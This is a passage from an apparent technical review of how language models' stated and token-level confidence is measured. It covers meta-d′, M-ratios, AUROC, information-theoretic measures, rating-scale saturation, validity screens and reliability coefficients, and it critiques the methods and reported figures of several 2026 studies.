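The reversal probably reflects a coarser use of the rating scale as well as a harder task. With a finely graded scale, ideal observers with the same two meta-d′ values would have AUROCs of about 0.83 and 0.77. DeepSeek came close to its figure, but Mistral fell well short. The models used all five ratings only on the sentiment task. On the others, Mistral used essentially two. Using so few ratings produces many ties, which pull AUROC toward 0.5, whereas meta-d′ takes the number of ratings into account.

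On the sentiment task, DeepSeek and Mistral were wrong more often than right when they gave the lowest confidence rating, so reversing those answers would have made them more accurate. That rating accounted for less than 2% of each model's trials.

### How stated risks move the criterion

Servajean and Servajean also tested whether the models become more cautious when a mistake matters more. They used the same three tasks but did not ask for confidence ratings. The prompt either described one of the two answers (S1 or S2) as high-risk or did not mention risk. A lower c means the model needs more evidence to answer S1. Each cell below gives c when S1 is high-risk, when no risk is mentioned, and when S2 is high-risk.

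| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −0.63, 0.25, 0.93 | 0.14, 0.21, 0.31 | 0.14, 0.39, 0.70 |
| Speech or writing | −1.21, −0.13, 1.00 | −0.43, 0.05, 0.23 | −0.27, 0.17, 0.15 |
| Missing "the" | −1.43, −0.03, 0.77 | 0.39, 0.36, 0.83 | 0.12, 0.21, 0.57 |

GPT-5 moved away from the risky answer every time, and by far more than DeepSeek or Mistral. DeepSeek did not respond measurably to the risk on S1 in the missing-word task, and Mistral did not respond to the risk on S2 in the speech task.

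GPT-5 had a d′ of 3.24 on the sentiment task. Without a stated risk, it would answer S1 to about 97% of the S1 sentences and 9% of the S2 sentences. With a risk on S1, those figures would fall to about 84% and 1%. If the model had switched some of its S1 answers to S2 at random, d′ would have dropped to about 2.4. But d′ did not clearly change on this task, so the model must have switched mainly the answers for which it had the least evidence.

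Stating a risk therefore acts much more like a change of criterion than changing the temperature does. The effect is not always purely on the criterion, because d′ also changed clearly in four of the 27 comparisons between risk conditions, by as much as 41% for GPT-5 on the missing-word task. The results also do not show that the models consulted the confidence they would have stated, since they were not asked to state it in this experiment.

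### Questions without a two-way answer

Most questions that people ask language models have more than two possible answers. This is a problem for the M-ratio because d′ comes from a choice between two options. Cacioli argues that an open question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" offers no such choice, and that applying the method anyway makes the calculation circular.

The software requires two possible answers, each with its own confidence ratings. For an open question, the researcher can sort the model's answers into eight groups by confidence and treat the lower four as one "answer" and the upper four as the other. The correctness of the model's answer replaces the stimulus. d′ then measures how well the boundary between the fourth and fifth groups separates right answers from wrong ones, and meta-d′ measures how well the remaining boundaries do. Both are calculated from the same table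 of confidence and correctness, so if the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, they must be equal. The M-ratio is then 1 regardless of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Cacioli withdrew the M-ratios reported in an earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* because the differences between models had come mostly from unequal widths of the distributions. The M-ratios ranked the models in almost the same order as the slopes of their z-ROC lines did, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

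In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) still used the M-ratio on open questions. Cacioli ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct twice on the same 3,000 TriviaQA questions, once with its parameters compressed to about five bits each and once at 16 bits, and concludes that AUROC is stable across these levels of precision but the M-ratio is not.

| Subject | M-ratio, compressed | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, compressed | AUROC, 16-bit |
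|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The four subjects rank in the same order by AUROC at both levels of precision, but their M-ratios at the two levels have no rank correlation. The study attributes this to compression changing the difficulty of the subjects by different amounts, as measured by d′, but d′ does not measure difficulty here. At 16 bits, science had the lowest d′ of the four subjects, although the model got more questions right in science than in arts or history.

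The circularity objection explains the numbers better. The eight M-ratios vary widely but average 1.00, as expected if each is the ratio of two noisy estimates of the same quantity. The estimates were noisy. In the study's comparison of two fine-tuned versions of the model on the science questions, the 95% interval for the difference in meta-d′ ran from −0.46 to 0.42. In every subject, the change in meta-d′ between the two levels of precision was smaller than that.

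The evidence that AUROC is stable is also limited. It comes from four subjects and one model, and three of the four AUROCs at 16 bits are within 0.012 of each other. Another sample of questions could easily have put them in a different order.

Servajean and Servajean take a milder view of open questions. They say that researchers can still apply meta-d′ by relabelling each answer as right or wrong, but that some of its assumptions may then fail. They advise caution and note that some researchers prefer not to use it this way. The resulting number may carry some information about the shape of the confidence distributions, but it does not correct for difficulty, because the d′ in the denominator no longer measures how well the model does the task.

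A safer option is to change the task. Liu and colleagues describe a method called Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition, which turns multiple-choice questions into questions with two options. This restores a real two-way decision, but it measures the model on a different task from the one a user would give it.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, kept the open-ended questions. They asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. Liu and colleagues describe this as a way to estimate meta-d′, but the formula is for Type 2 d′, the simpler measure that Fleming and Lau criticize, which does not correct for difficulty.

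Type 2 d′ was 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT 5.2 was more likely to say it knew the answer. It did so for about 95% of the questions it got right and 77% of those it got wrong, compared with about 84% and 53% for Claude. Claude would therefore give a user fewer false assurances but more unnecessary warnings.

### Metacognitive information

Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from information theory. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed to measure how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. The uncertainty is the entropy H, in bits. For an answer with probability p of being right,

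H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 1 bit when right and wrong are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. The version that Cacioli uses divides the reduction by the uncertainty at the start:

Metacognitive information = [H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)] / H(correct)

Dayan works through an example from an experiment in which a person judged the tilt of a striped pattern. The person was right on 855 of 998 trials, which gives an entropy of 0.593 bits. On the 420 trials with high confidence, 415 answers were right, and the entropy was 0.093 bits. On the 578 trials with low confidence, 440 were right, and the entropy was 0.793 bits. The average of these two entropies, weighted by the number of trials, is 0.499 bits. Knowing the confidence therefore removed 0.094 bits, or 16% of the original uncertainty about whether an answer was right.

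This measure works for any kind of question and doesn't assume bell curves. Model A from the first section, which always gives 90% confidence, would score 0. Model B, which gives 95% when its answer is right and 60% when it is wrong, would score 1. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* applies measures of this kind to people deciding whether two photographs show the same face.

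Dividing by the entropy of correctness does not correct for difficulty the way the M-ratio does. On a two-way task, an ideal observer scores about 0.06 when d′ is 1 and about 0.19 when d′ is 2, although it uses all its evidence in both cases. Dayan describes another version that divides by the information an ideal observer with the same d′ would provide. This version follows the M-ratio closely when confidence rests on the same evidence as the answer, but it needs a d′, which can't be computed for open questions. Cacioli's measure avoids the circularity but loses most of the correction for difficulty.

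Another approach is to adjust for the difficulty of each question. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.87 for one model's stated confidence. Confidence was still associated with correct answers after adjusting for difficulty, so the model was not just giving lower numbers on harder cases. This adjustment helps interpret one model's confidence on one test, but it doesn't put models of different ability on a common scale.

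The July 2026 version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* applies metacognitive information to token confidence, not verbal confidence. The table gives the results at temperature 1.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Information, TriviaQA, old marking | Information, TriviaQA, new marking | Information, Natural Questions, new marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 48% | 0.292 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
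| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56% | 0.328 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58% | 0.276 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 63% | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

With the new marking, token confidence removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty about TriviaQA answers. It was least informative on science and technology questions for all four models. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered accuracy but barely changed how informative token confidence was, except for the base version of Llama-3.

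Among the four models, those with more informative confidence always gained more from selective answering. Keeping only the half of the answers with the highest token confidence raised the base model's accuracy from 48% to 74%, and Gemma-2's from 63% to 80%. AUROC ranks the models in the same order as the information scores, so it would have predicted the order of the gains just as well.

### How grading errors change the ranking

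All these measures depend on knowing which answers are right. With the old marking, Mistral had the most informative confidence of the four models on TriviaQA. With the new marking it is third. On Natural Questions it went from first to last, with its score falling from 0.243 to 0.085. (The study's abstract still names Gemma-2 as the least informative on both datasets, but its own table gives Mistral the lowest score on Natural Questions.)

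The old grader often missed right answers inside longer sentences, which can make confidence look better than it is. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. It answers 40 of these briefly, with high token confidence, and the other 20 in long sentences, with low token confidence. Of its 40 wrong answers, half have high confidence and half have low. The true AUROC is 0.58. If the grader marks the 20 long right answers wrong, the AUROC rises to 0.83, because low confidence in an answer marked wrong counts in the model's favor. If the grader instead misses 20 right answers at random, the AUROC falls slightly, to 0.56.

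The new grader also accepts an answer if a correct name or phrase appears word for word inside it. This raised its agreement with human judges from 0.76 to 0.86, and it wrongly accepted few answers as a result. The correction also undid the more general finding that models with lower accuracy on TriviaQA had more informative confidence. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness on TriviaQA was −1 with the old marking. It is now −0.8 on TriviaQA and 0 on Natural Questions. With only four models, −0.8 is weak evidence of any relationship.

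Two-way tasks such as Servajean and Servajean's largely avoid this problem, because the program only has to check which of two labels the model chose. The reference labels can still be wrong, particularly on the sentiment task, where they come from human judgment.

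## How the rating scale shapes the number

Language models use only a few of the 101 whole numbers on a confidence scale from 0 to 100. One reason is scale anchoring, the influence of particular numbers or endpoints on the confidence a model states. Another is saturation, the clustering of nearly all statements at the top of the scale. Both limit discrimination, because we can't use stated confidence to rank two answers that have the same number.

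Dai (2026), in *Rescaling Confidence*, gave six models 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, 1,319 math problems from GSM8K and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. After each answer, the model stated its confidence as a whole number between two limits. The prompt explained that the lower limit meant no confidence at all and the upper limit absolute certainty. With limits of 0 and 100, the responses looked like this:

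| Model | Commonest value | Its share of responses | Share of the three commonest | Distinct values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |

Depending on the model, between 89% and 97% of the numbers were multiples of five.

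### Changing the limits

Dai then varied the scale by making it coarser, raising its lower limit, or choosing irregular limits such as 3 and 38. To compare scales, Dai converted every response to a value between 0 and 1, so that 15 on a 0–20 scale became 0.75. The table gives M-ratios for five of the scales. The last column gives the share of responses on the 3–38 scale that were clearly outside its limits (40 or above, or 1 or below).

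| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 3–38 | Out of range, 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 18.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 12.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 21.2% |

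Every model did best on the 0–20 scale. Its advantage over the 0–100 scale was between 0.03 and 0.07 and was statistically significant for each model. The advantage stayed the same size when Dai raised the temperature for two models or reworded the prompt for GPT-5.2.

The models' responses crowded together on the 60–100 scale, though they should have spread over the 40 available points because 60 now meant no confidence. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's responses covered about 3 points, compared with about 12 on the 0–100 scale.

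Only seven of the 36 numbers on the 3–38 scale are multiples of five, yet they drew between 58% and 68% of the responses. Some responses also fell outside the scale, which is a clearer error because the prompt stated both limits. This almost never happened on the 0–100 scale.

### Whether 0–20 is the better scale

Dai recommends a 0–20 scale as an alternative to 0–100, but the M-ratios only weakly support this because it is unclear what their d′ measures. Dai presents d′ as a measure of the task itself and applies a confidence threshold only for meta-d′. But MMLU questions have four options and GSM8K problems have none, so neither has the two-way choice that d′ requires. If the d′ came from the confidence ratings, the circularity objection to M-ratios on open questions would apply.

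The published figures give reason to doubt that d′ measures only how well a model does the task. Dividing a model's meta-d′ by its M-ratio gives its d′. For Llama-4-Scout, this is about 2.00 on the 0–100 scale and 1.87 on the 0–20 scale, although its accuracy was nearly the same on both (72.0% and 72.6%). If d′ measured only task performance, it would have stayed about the same too. Scout's meta-d′ rose by only 2%, from 1.52 to 1.55, so most of the improvement in its M-ratio comes from the smaller d′. For Gemini and the two Qwen models, meta-d′ rose by 7% to 10%.

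The thresholds also make measured sensitivity depend on the rating scale. Dai counts confidence as high if it exceeds 0.9 after conversion, or alternatively 0.95. A response of 95 converts to 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but to 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, which is below both thresholds. Suppose a model rates the answers it is surest of 95 and the rest 90 on both scales. Its AUROC is the same on both. But the 0.9 threshold separates the two groups of answers on the 0–100 scale, while neither threshold does on the 60–100 scale, so its measured sensitivity drops to about zero there.

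This can't be the whole explanation for the loss under 60–100. Gemini and Qwen3-30B mostly answered 100, which converts to 1 on either scale, and they lost nearly as much as the others. Lowering the upper limit from 100 to 97 had a smaller effect, reducing every model's M-ratio by 0.02. Dai concludes that 100 is a particularly strong anchor, but this is doubtful because the 0.9 threshold alone could produce a difference that small. A response of 90 does not exceed the threshold on the 0–100 scale but does on the 0–97 scale, where it converts to 0.93.

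AUROC needs no threshold, so it would be the natural way to check the recommendation. Dai reports it only for the 0–100 scale, where it ranges from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2, so it is unknown whether the 0–20 scale's advantage holds for AUROC.

Even the AUROCs for the 0–100 scale are hard to accept, because some of them contradict other figures in the same paper. Gemini got 82% of the MMLU questions right. It gave a confidence of 100 on 66.1% of them, and 83% of those answers were right, so about 62% of its wrong answers had the highest possible rating. No right answer can be rated above these, so even if Gemini's confidence ordered everything else perfectly, its AUROC on MMLU could not exceed 0.58. The same calculation gives limits of 0.63 for GSM8K and 0.64 for TruthfulQA, but the reported average over the three is 0.79. Qwen3-30B's reported AUROC of 0.74 also exceeds its average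 limit of 0.69. Either these AUROCs or the accuracies at the most common confidence value must be wrong, and the error could also affect meta-d′, which comes from the same responses.

The expected calibration error (ECE) was also 0.02 to 0.04 lower on the 0–20 scale, but this difference almost disappears when each bin holds the same number of answers.

The 0–20 scale does seem to make responses more varied. It has 21 steps, one for each multiple of five from 0 to 100, so it removes few of the values the models were using. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's responses rose from 1.48 bits on the 0–100 scale to 2.85 bits on the 0–20 scale, which means it spread them much more evenly. Still, 61% of the responses on the 0–20 scale were anchored at 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. GPT-5.2's usual 95 corresponds to 19, which is not one of these anchors, so some answers it would have rated 95% on the 0–100 scale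 probably became 75% or 100% on the 0–20 scale.

A second comparison found almost no benefit from a coarser scale. Merdjanovska and colleagues repeated their classification tests with a scale from 0 to 9. On the film reviews, Qwen3-32B used seven values instead of eight, and most responses were 8 or 9. Averaged over four datasets, the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected rose from 0.713 to 0.716 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.771 to 0.773 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They did not test a 0–20 scale, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Anyone choosing a scale would do well to compare AUROCs on their own questions first.

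### How ties reorder the methods

Crowding also affects comparisons between verbal confidence and other methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods on the four datasets. In the first, the model states its confidence once. In the second, it gives its two best guesses with a confidence for each, and only the first is used. The third averages four stated confidences. In the fourth, the agreement method, the model gives a label four times, and the share of the most common label is the confidence. The fifth is token confidence.

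| Method (Qwen3-32B) | Area, straight lines | Area, steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 |
| Confidence in the better of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 |
| Token confidence | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 |

Agreement among answers ranks first when straight lines join the points of the curve and last when the curve moves in steps, because four answers can agree to only a few different degrees. Suppose all four agree on 80% of the questions, and 75% of those labels are right. These labels are all tied, so no threshold lets a user reject only some of them. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the user rejects everything. A straight line therefore rises from 75% to 100% across a stretch that contains no thresholds, which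 gives the method an average accuracy of 87.5% there. The stepped curve stays at 75%, which is the accuracy the user would get.

AUROC, which counts ties as half, also ranks agreement last, so agreement's first place was an artifact. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement similarly fell from first to last of the four methods that the model's service allowed. Letting the models reason first did not remove the crowding, and the five most common values still made up about 90% of each model's stated confidences.

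### Recovering finer values from the digits

The remedy that Merdjanovska and colleagues propose for ties, weighting each possible digit by its probability, uses this formula:

confidence = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d)

where d runs from 0 to 9. Suppose the model gives the tens digit 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2. For the units digit, it gives 5 a probability of 0.7, 0 a probability of 0.2 and 8 a probability of 0.1. The first sum is 88 and the second is 4.3, so the confidence is 92.3. Another answer for which the model also wrote "95" might come out at 94.1, and a threshold can now fall between them.

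The formula is an approximation because the probabilities of the units digit depend on the tens digit, and a service reports them only for the tens digit the model wrote. This has little effect on the result, since the tens digit contributes most of the sum.

On the stepped curve, the method raised the average area from 0.713 to 0.736. Averaging four stated confidences reached almost the same figure, 0.734, but used four times as many tokens. The method's values had an average rank correlation of 0.89 with the numbers the model wrote, so the method mostly adds resolution.

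### Saturation in small models

Confidence ratings can cluster so tightly on a scale that hardly any variation is left to recover. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 TriviaQA questions to seven models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek lines, with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Cacioli set the temperature to zero and prompted each model for an answer, then for a confidence rating from 0 to 100.

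On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or above, and the share for individual models ranged from 72.4% to 96.8%. The models answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly, so ratings this high were not justified. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and for most models it depended on the few answers that did not get a top rating.

Token confidence hardly predicted verbal confidence, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because verbal confidence barely varied. When Cacioli averaged the stated confidence for each question across the models, the rank correlation with the question's difficulty was 0.50. The small departures from the ceiling were therefore not pure noise.

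### A screen for unusable confidence

Cacioli also put each model through a validity screen, a set of checks to run before calculating any calibration error or AUROC. The idea comes from personality questionnaires, where a psychologist does not interpret the scores of someone who answers "true" to every item.

The screen first divides confidence into high (50 or more) and low (below 50). Suppose a model answers 500 questions:

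| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 345 | 146 |
| Low confidence | 5 | 4 |

It then goes through these steps in order:

| Step | Check | Outcome | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than three distinct values, or more than 95% of responses on one side | Invalid | 98.2% high |
| 2 | Any cell of the table below 5 | Insufficient data | Smallest cell is 4 |
| 3 | At least 95% of responses on one side | Warning only | 98.2% |
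| 4 | At least half of right answers have low confidence | Invalid | 1.4% |
| 5 | At least 95% of wrong answers have high confidence | Invalid | 97.3% |
| 6 | Right answers have low confidence more often than wrong ones | Invalid | 1.4% against 2.7% |
| 7 | Correlation between confidence and correctness | Reported only | – |

Steps 4 to 6 also require a statistical interval that supports the verdict. Without one, the outcome is "Indeterminate". The example model fails at the first step. All seven real models were also Invalid, and two of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, never gave a confidence below 50.

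Cacioli (2026) corrected the screen in a November version of *Screen Before You Interpret*. The screen was meant to detect models that are confident about everything, but its second step could prevent this, because such models leave the cell for wrong answers with low confidence nearly empty. The new version calculates each rate if at least ten answers are available for it. It also calls a model Valid only if right answers get high confidence measurably more often than wrong ones do, whereas a model that chose between high and low confidence at random could pass the earlier version.

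The screen now begins by removing unanswered questions and any confidence value that came from the researcher's software. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), the program that read the models' replies recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find one, and 980 of the 1,500 values for GPT-oss-120B were this default. The first version of the study treated these defaults as the model's own confidence and reported an AUROC of 0.530. The AUROC on the 518 genuine responses was 0.800.

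The correction also withdraws a claim the saturation study relied on, that models judged Invalid had been shown to discriminate worse. The comparison behind this claim used the same responses for the screen and the AUROC, and a scoring error caused part of the difference.

The cut at 50 is a further weakness. Cacioli applied the corrected screen to 33 models that had answered MMLU questions, and found 24 Invalid with the cut at 50 but 28 or 29 Valid with the cut between 90 and 95. An Invalid verdict at 50 therefore means that 50 is a useless threshold, and even a model that ranks its answers well between 80 and 100 would get the same verdict. A Valid verdict is also weak evidence of good discrimination, since Gemma 3 12B passed at 95 with an AUROC of 0.505. For the seven small models, the low AUROCs are better evidence of poor discrimination than the verdicts are.

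### The ten-category prompt

Cacioli had expected that a scale made of words might help some of the small models. A second prompt gave them ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings no longer clustered at the top of the scale, but most of the models stopped answering the questions, and five of the seven got fewer than 5% right. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still got 65% right, but only 31% of its replies were readable. The DeepSeek model produced only 71 readable replies.

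The wording of the prompt probably caused this. The numeric prompt told the models that they were answering trivia questions and should state their confidence after the answer. The categorical prompt asked them to classify their confidence in "the answer above", without reasoning or explanation, and did not ask for an answer. Many of the models may therefore have picked a category without answering the question. Cacioli leaves open whether a simpler set of categories would work, and the experiment cannot show whether using words instead of numbers reduces saturation.

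### Larger models

Results from models of 3 to 9 billion parameters may not hold for large ones. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) also used TriviaQA, after correcting mistakes in the benchmark, and found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the stated confidence of two models from different families. The exact figures are uncertain because the test had only 100 questions and the models made nine and eight errors, but both are far above the 0.683 of the best small model.

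Cacioli's atlas of 33 models covers a wider range of sizes. Saturation was common there too, with the median model giving a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions. Discrimination varied much more. The average AUROC was 0.697, but Gemma 3 1B, which gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the questions, had an AUROC of 0.498, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.806. A model can thus give most of its ratings in the top tenth of the scale and still rank its answers fairly well within that range.

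Size alone doesn't explain the differences. Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.565, but Gemma 4 31B, which is only slightly larger, reached 0.771. GPT-5.4 reached 0.649, less than the small open model GPT-oss-20B at 0.793. All these figures come from multiple-choice questions and a single prompt, and the models also differed in accuracy.

### Why the numbers crowd at the top

Dai attributes the crowding to some numbers appearing much more often than others in training text. In two of the open models, Dai looked at the probabilities at the point where the model writes its confidence. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five had 92% of the probability in one model and 94% in the other. On the 0–20 scale, they had 67% and 70%. The preference therefore shows up in the models' token probabilities, but Dai did not count numbers in any training text, so its source remains a guess. Frequency might explain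 why a model says 95 instead of 93, but it doesn't explain why models rarely say 35, which is just as round.

Training may also teach models to sound sure. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for the origin of stated confidence in models whose training data is public. For each question, they retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence rating. They estimated each document's influence on the rating by comparing how training on the document and training on the rating would change the model. They then paired documents from the two groups and counted how often each group's document had more influence.

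In OLMo2-7B, documents about the question's subject influenced the confidence ratings more than general talk of confidence did 1.42 times as often as they influenced them less. In OLMo2-13B this ratio was 0.78, so general talk of confidence more often had the greater influence. Later training stages raised the ratio in some models and lowered it in others. The ratio suggests that a model can learn how people express confidence separately from what it knows about the subject. It does not show why the ratings are high, and estimates of influence are noisy for single documents.

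The direct test would compare a model's stated confidence before and after it is trained to follow instructions. Cacioli had planned to do this with Llama-3-8B, but the base model did not state any confidence. Comparing successive versions of a finished model is a weaker test. The atlas took questions that Claude Opus 4.1 had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. On the ones that Opus 4.5 still got wrong, mean confidence fell from 89.1 to 81.2. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions chosen in the same way from Gemma 3 27B's errors, but on the rest it was about as confident as its predecessor. Both newer models had a higher AUROC, but only Opus became less confident in its remaining errors. This comparison does not show which change in training was responsible.

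The wording of the question may also affect the stated confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* that an unsure model is swayed by whatever claim it is shown. If it is asked how confident it is that a person was born in 1980, the mention of 1980 would itself raise its confidence in that date.

Finally, a model may give a rating of 95 because it is nearly certain, and with good reason. On easy questions, this is hard to distinguish from a habit of giving 95. On harder questions, confidence that reflected real certainty would fall along with accuracy. GPT-5.2's ratings of 95 were fairly close to justified on MMLU, where 89% of the answers with that rating were right. On TruthfulQA the share was 81%, but 95 was still its most common rating. Qwen3-30B gave a rating of 100 on 57% of the TruthfulQA questions and was right on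 only 67% of those. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) describes the same habit on a scale from 1 to 9. Models rating the reading difficulty of texts seldom gave a confidence below 7, even for Greek textbooks, on which they did poorly.

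## How wording and response format change the number

Requests for a model's confidence can differ in wording ("How sure are you?" or "How likely is it that your answer is right?") and in response format (a percentage or a label such as "fairly confident"). If two requests produce unrelated ratings for the same answers, at least one of them is a poor measure of how likely those answers are to be right. Psychologists use reliability coefficients to check questionnaires for this problem, and the same coefficients work for language models.

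### Reliability coefficients

Test–retest reliability is the agreement between two sets of ratings from asking the same question twice. For a language model, this means sending the same prompt with the same settings in separate conversations. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between ratings from two prompts that mean the same thing but differ in wording or format. Researchers usually report both as correlations. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the common range for established human questionnaires.

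Retesting is still necessary when the temperature is set to zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists rounding differences in the computation and unannounced model updates among the causes of variation between runs. The interface also matters. In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), GPT-4o mini rated metaphors for qualities such as familiarity in two separate sessions. The two sets of ratings correlated above 0.90 through the programming interface, but between 0.66 and 0.91 through the ChatGPT interface. If confidence ratings behave the same way, figures from programming interfaces overstate the reliability that ordinary users get.

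An ordinary correlation ignores any constant difference between two sets of ratings. Suppose a model rates four answers 90, 80, 70 and 60 with one wording, and 80, 70, 60 and 50 with another. The correlation is 1, but a user who checks every answer rated below 75 would check two answers with the first wording and three with the second. The intraclass correlation (ICC) can take such differences into account. It has two main versions:

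ICC (consistency) = V_answers / (V_answers + V_error)

ICC (agreement) = V_answers / (V_answers + V_wordings + V_error)

V_answers is the variance between answers, V_wordings is the variance between the average ratings under each wording, and V_error is the remaining variance. In the example these are 167, 50 and 0, so consistency is 1 and agreement is 0.77. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, because consistency above agreement reveals a systematic difference. *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* (Qin, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) notes that there is no consensus on which formula suits test–retest studies, so researchers need to say which one they used. Under Koo and Li's guideline, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity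 physical function* applies, values below 0.5 are poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent.

### How unreliability limits the correlation with correctness

Random error in a rating weakens its correlation with everything else, including correctness. The attenuation formula gives the size of the loss:

r_observed = r_true · √(R_confidence · R_correctness)

Here r_true is the correlation without random error, and the two R values are the reliabilities of the confidence ratings and of the grading. Since r_true cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Lin gives the example of a measure with a reliability of 0.40 and a criterion without error, where the highest possible correlation is √0.40, or about 0.63.

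Suppose a model's confidence would correlate at 0.50 with correctness if it contained no random error. If the confidence has a reliability of 0.40 and the grading is perfect, the observed correlation is 0.50 × √0.40 = 0.32. If the grading has a reliability of 0.80, the observed correlation falls to 0.28. The formula assumes that errors in confidence and errors in grading are unrelated. The grader that missed right answers inside long sentences violated this assumption, and its errors could make confidence look better than it was.

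Averaging the ratings from several wordings reduces random error. If each of k wordings has reliability R, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

R_average = k·R / (1 + (k − 1)·R)

With R at 0.40, the average of four wordings has a reliability of 0.73, and the highest possible correlation with correctness rises from 0.63 to 0.85. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the wordings share, such as general overconfidence.

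A reliability coefficient also requires ratings that vary between answers. Model A from the first section always states 90%, so its ratings are identical when repeated, but the correlation between the two sets is undefined because neither set varies. If a model rates nearly everything 95, a few unusual ratings largely determine the coefficient.

### Small changes of wording

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 factual questions, wording the request for confidence in two ways. In one, the models had to rate their confidence in the answer between 0 and 1. In the other, they had to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude. When the models could search the web, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.86.

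These values are as high as those of a good human questionnaire, but the test was easy because the two wordings were nearly identical and used the same scale. With 100 questions, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.90. A constant shift between the wordings would not change the correlation. Without a repeat of the same wording, it's also unclear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the rewording rather than ordinary variation between runs.

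Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested 11 models and many more wordings. They define three properties of a confidence measure:

- Robustness is high if confidence stays the same when the prompt changes but the meaning of the answer does not.
- Stability is high if confidence is the same for differently worded answers with the same meaning.
- Sensitivity is high if confidence differs more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

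They calculate robustness as

robustness = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ SDᵢ

where SDᵢ is the standard deviation of the confidence in the answer to question i across prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stability uses the same formula across sampled answers that share a meaning.

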